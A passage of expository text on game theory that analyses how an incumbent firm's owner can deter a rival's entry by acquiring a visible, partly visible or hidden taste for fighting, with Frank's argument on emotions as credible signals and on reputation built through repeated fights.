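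Now suppose the incumbent's owner acquires a taste for fighting, so that a fight has a utility of 1.5 for her. If the rival entered, she would fight and the rival would get −1, so a rival that can see this stays out. The owner then gets 2 by both her new utility function and her old one, which is more than the 1 she would have had without the new taste. Her taste for fighting leads to no fights, whereas Gandhi's pill would have led to killings. Like Ulysses with his ropes, she restrains herself, but she does it to influence someone else.

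If the rival can't observe the owner's taste for fighting, acquiring it never helps her by her original function and sometimes harms her. Let *q* be the rival's probability that she has the taste. Entering is worth −1 × *q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 1 − 2*q* to the rival, so it enters if *q* is below 1/2. Acquiring the taste in secret doesn't change *q*, so it doesn't affect whether the rival enters. If the rival stays out, the owner gets 2 with or without the taste. If it enters, the taste makes her fight, and by her original function she gets 0 instead of 1. A rival that realises this will expect her not to have acquired the taste, and will enter.

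Many tastes are partly visible. Suppose the rival notices the owner's taste with probability *r* and enters if it does not. With the taste, she gets 2 with probability *r* and 0 otherwise, an average of 2*r* by her original utility function. Without it she gets 1, so the taste is worth acquiring only if *r* exceeds 1/2. The economist Robert Frank has argued that emotions such as anger can serve this purpose because they show in people's faces and voices and are hard to fake.

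If a taste were easy to fake, the owner would do better to pretend to have it, because she could still avoid a costly fight by accommodating a rival who entered anyway. But rivals would learn to ignore signs of the taste, and owners who really had it would lose their advantage too.

An owner who faces several rivals in turn can also convince them by fighting. If they think she may have a taste for fighting, seeing her fight the first rival will make them more confident that she does. The fight lowers her utility by 1 under her original function, and each later rival who stays out because of it raises her utility by 1. Fighting can therefore be worthwhile even for an owner who dislikes it, so a rival who has watched her fight twice still can't be sure whether she enjoys it or is protecting her profits.
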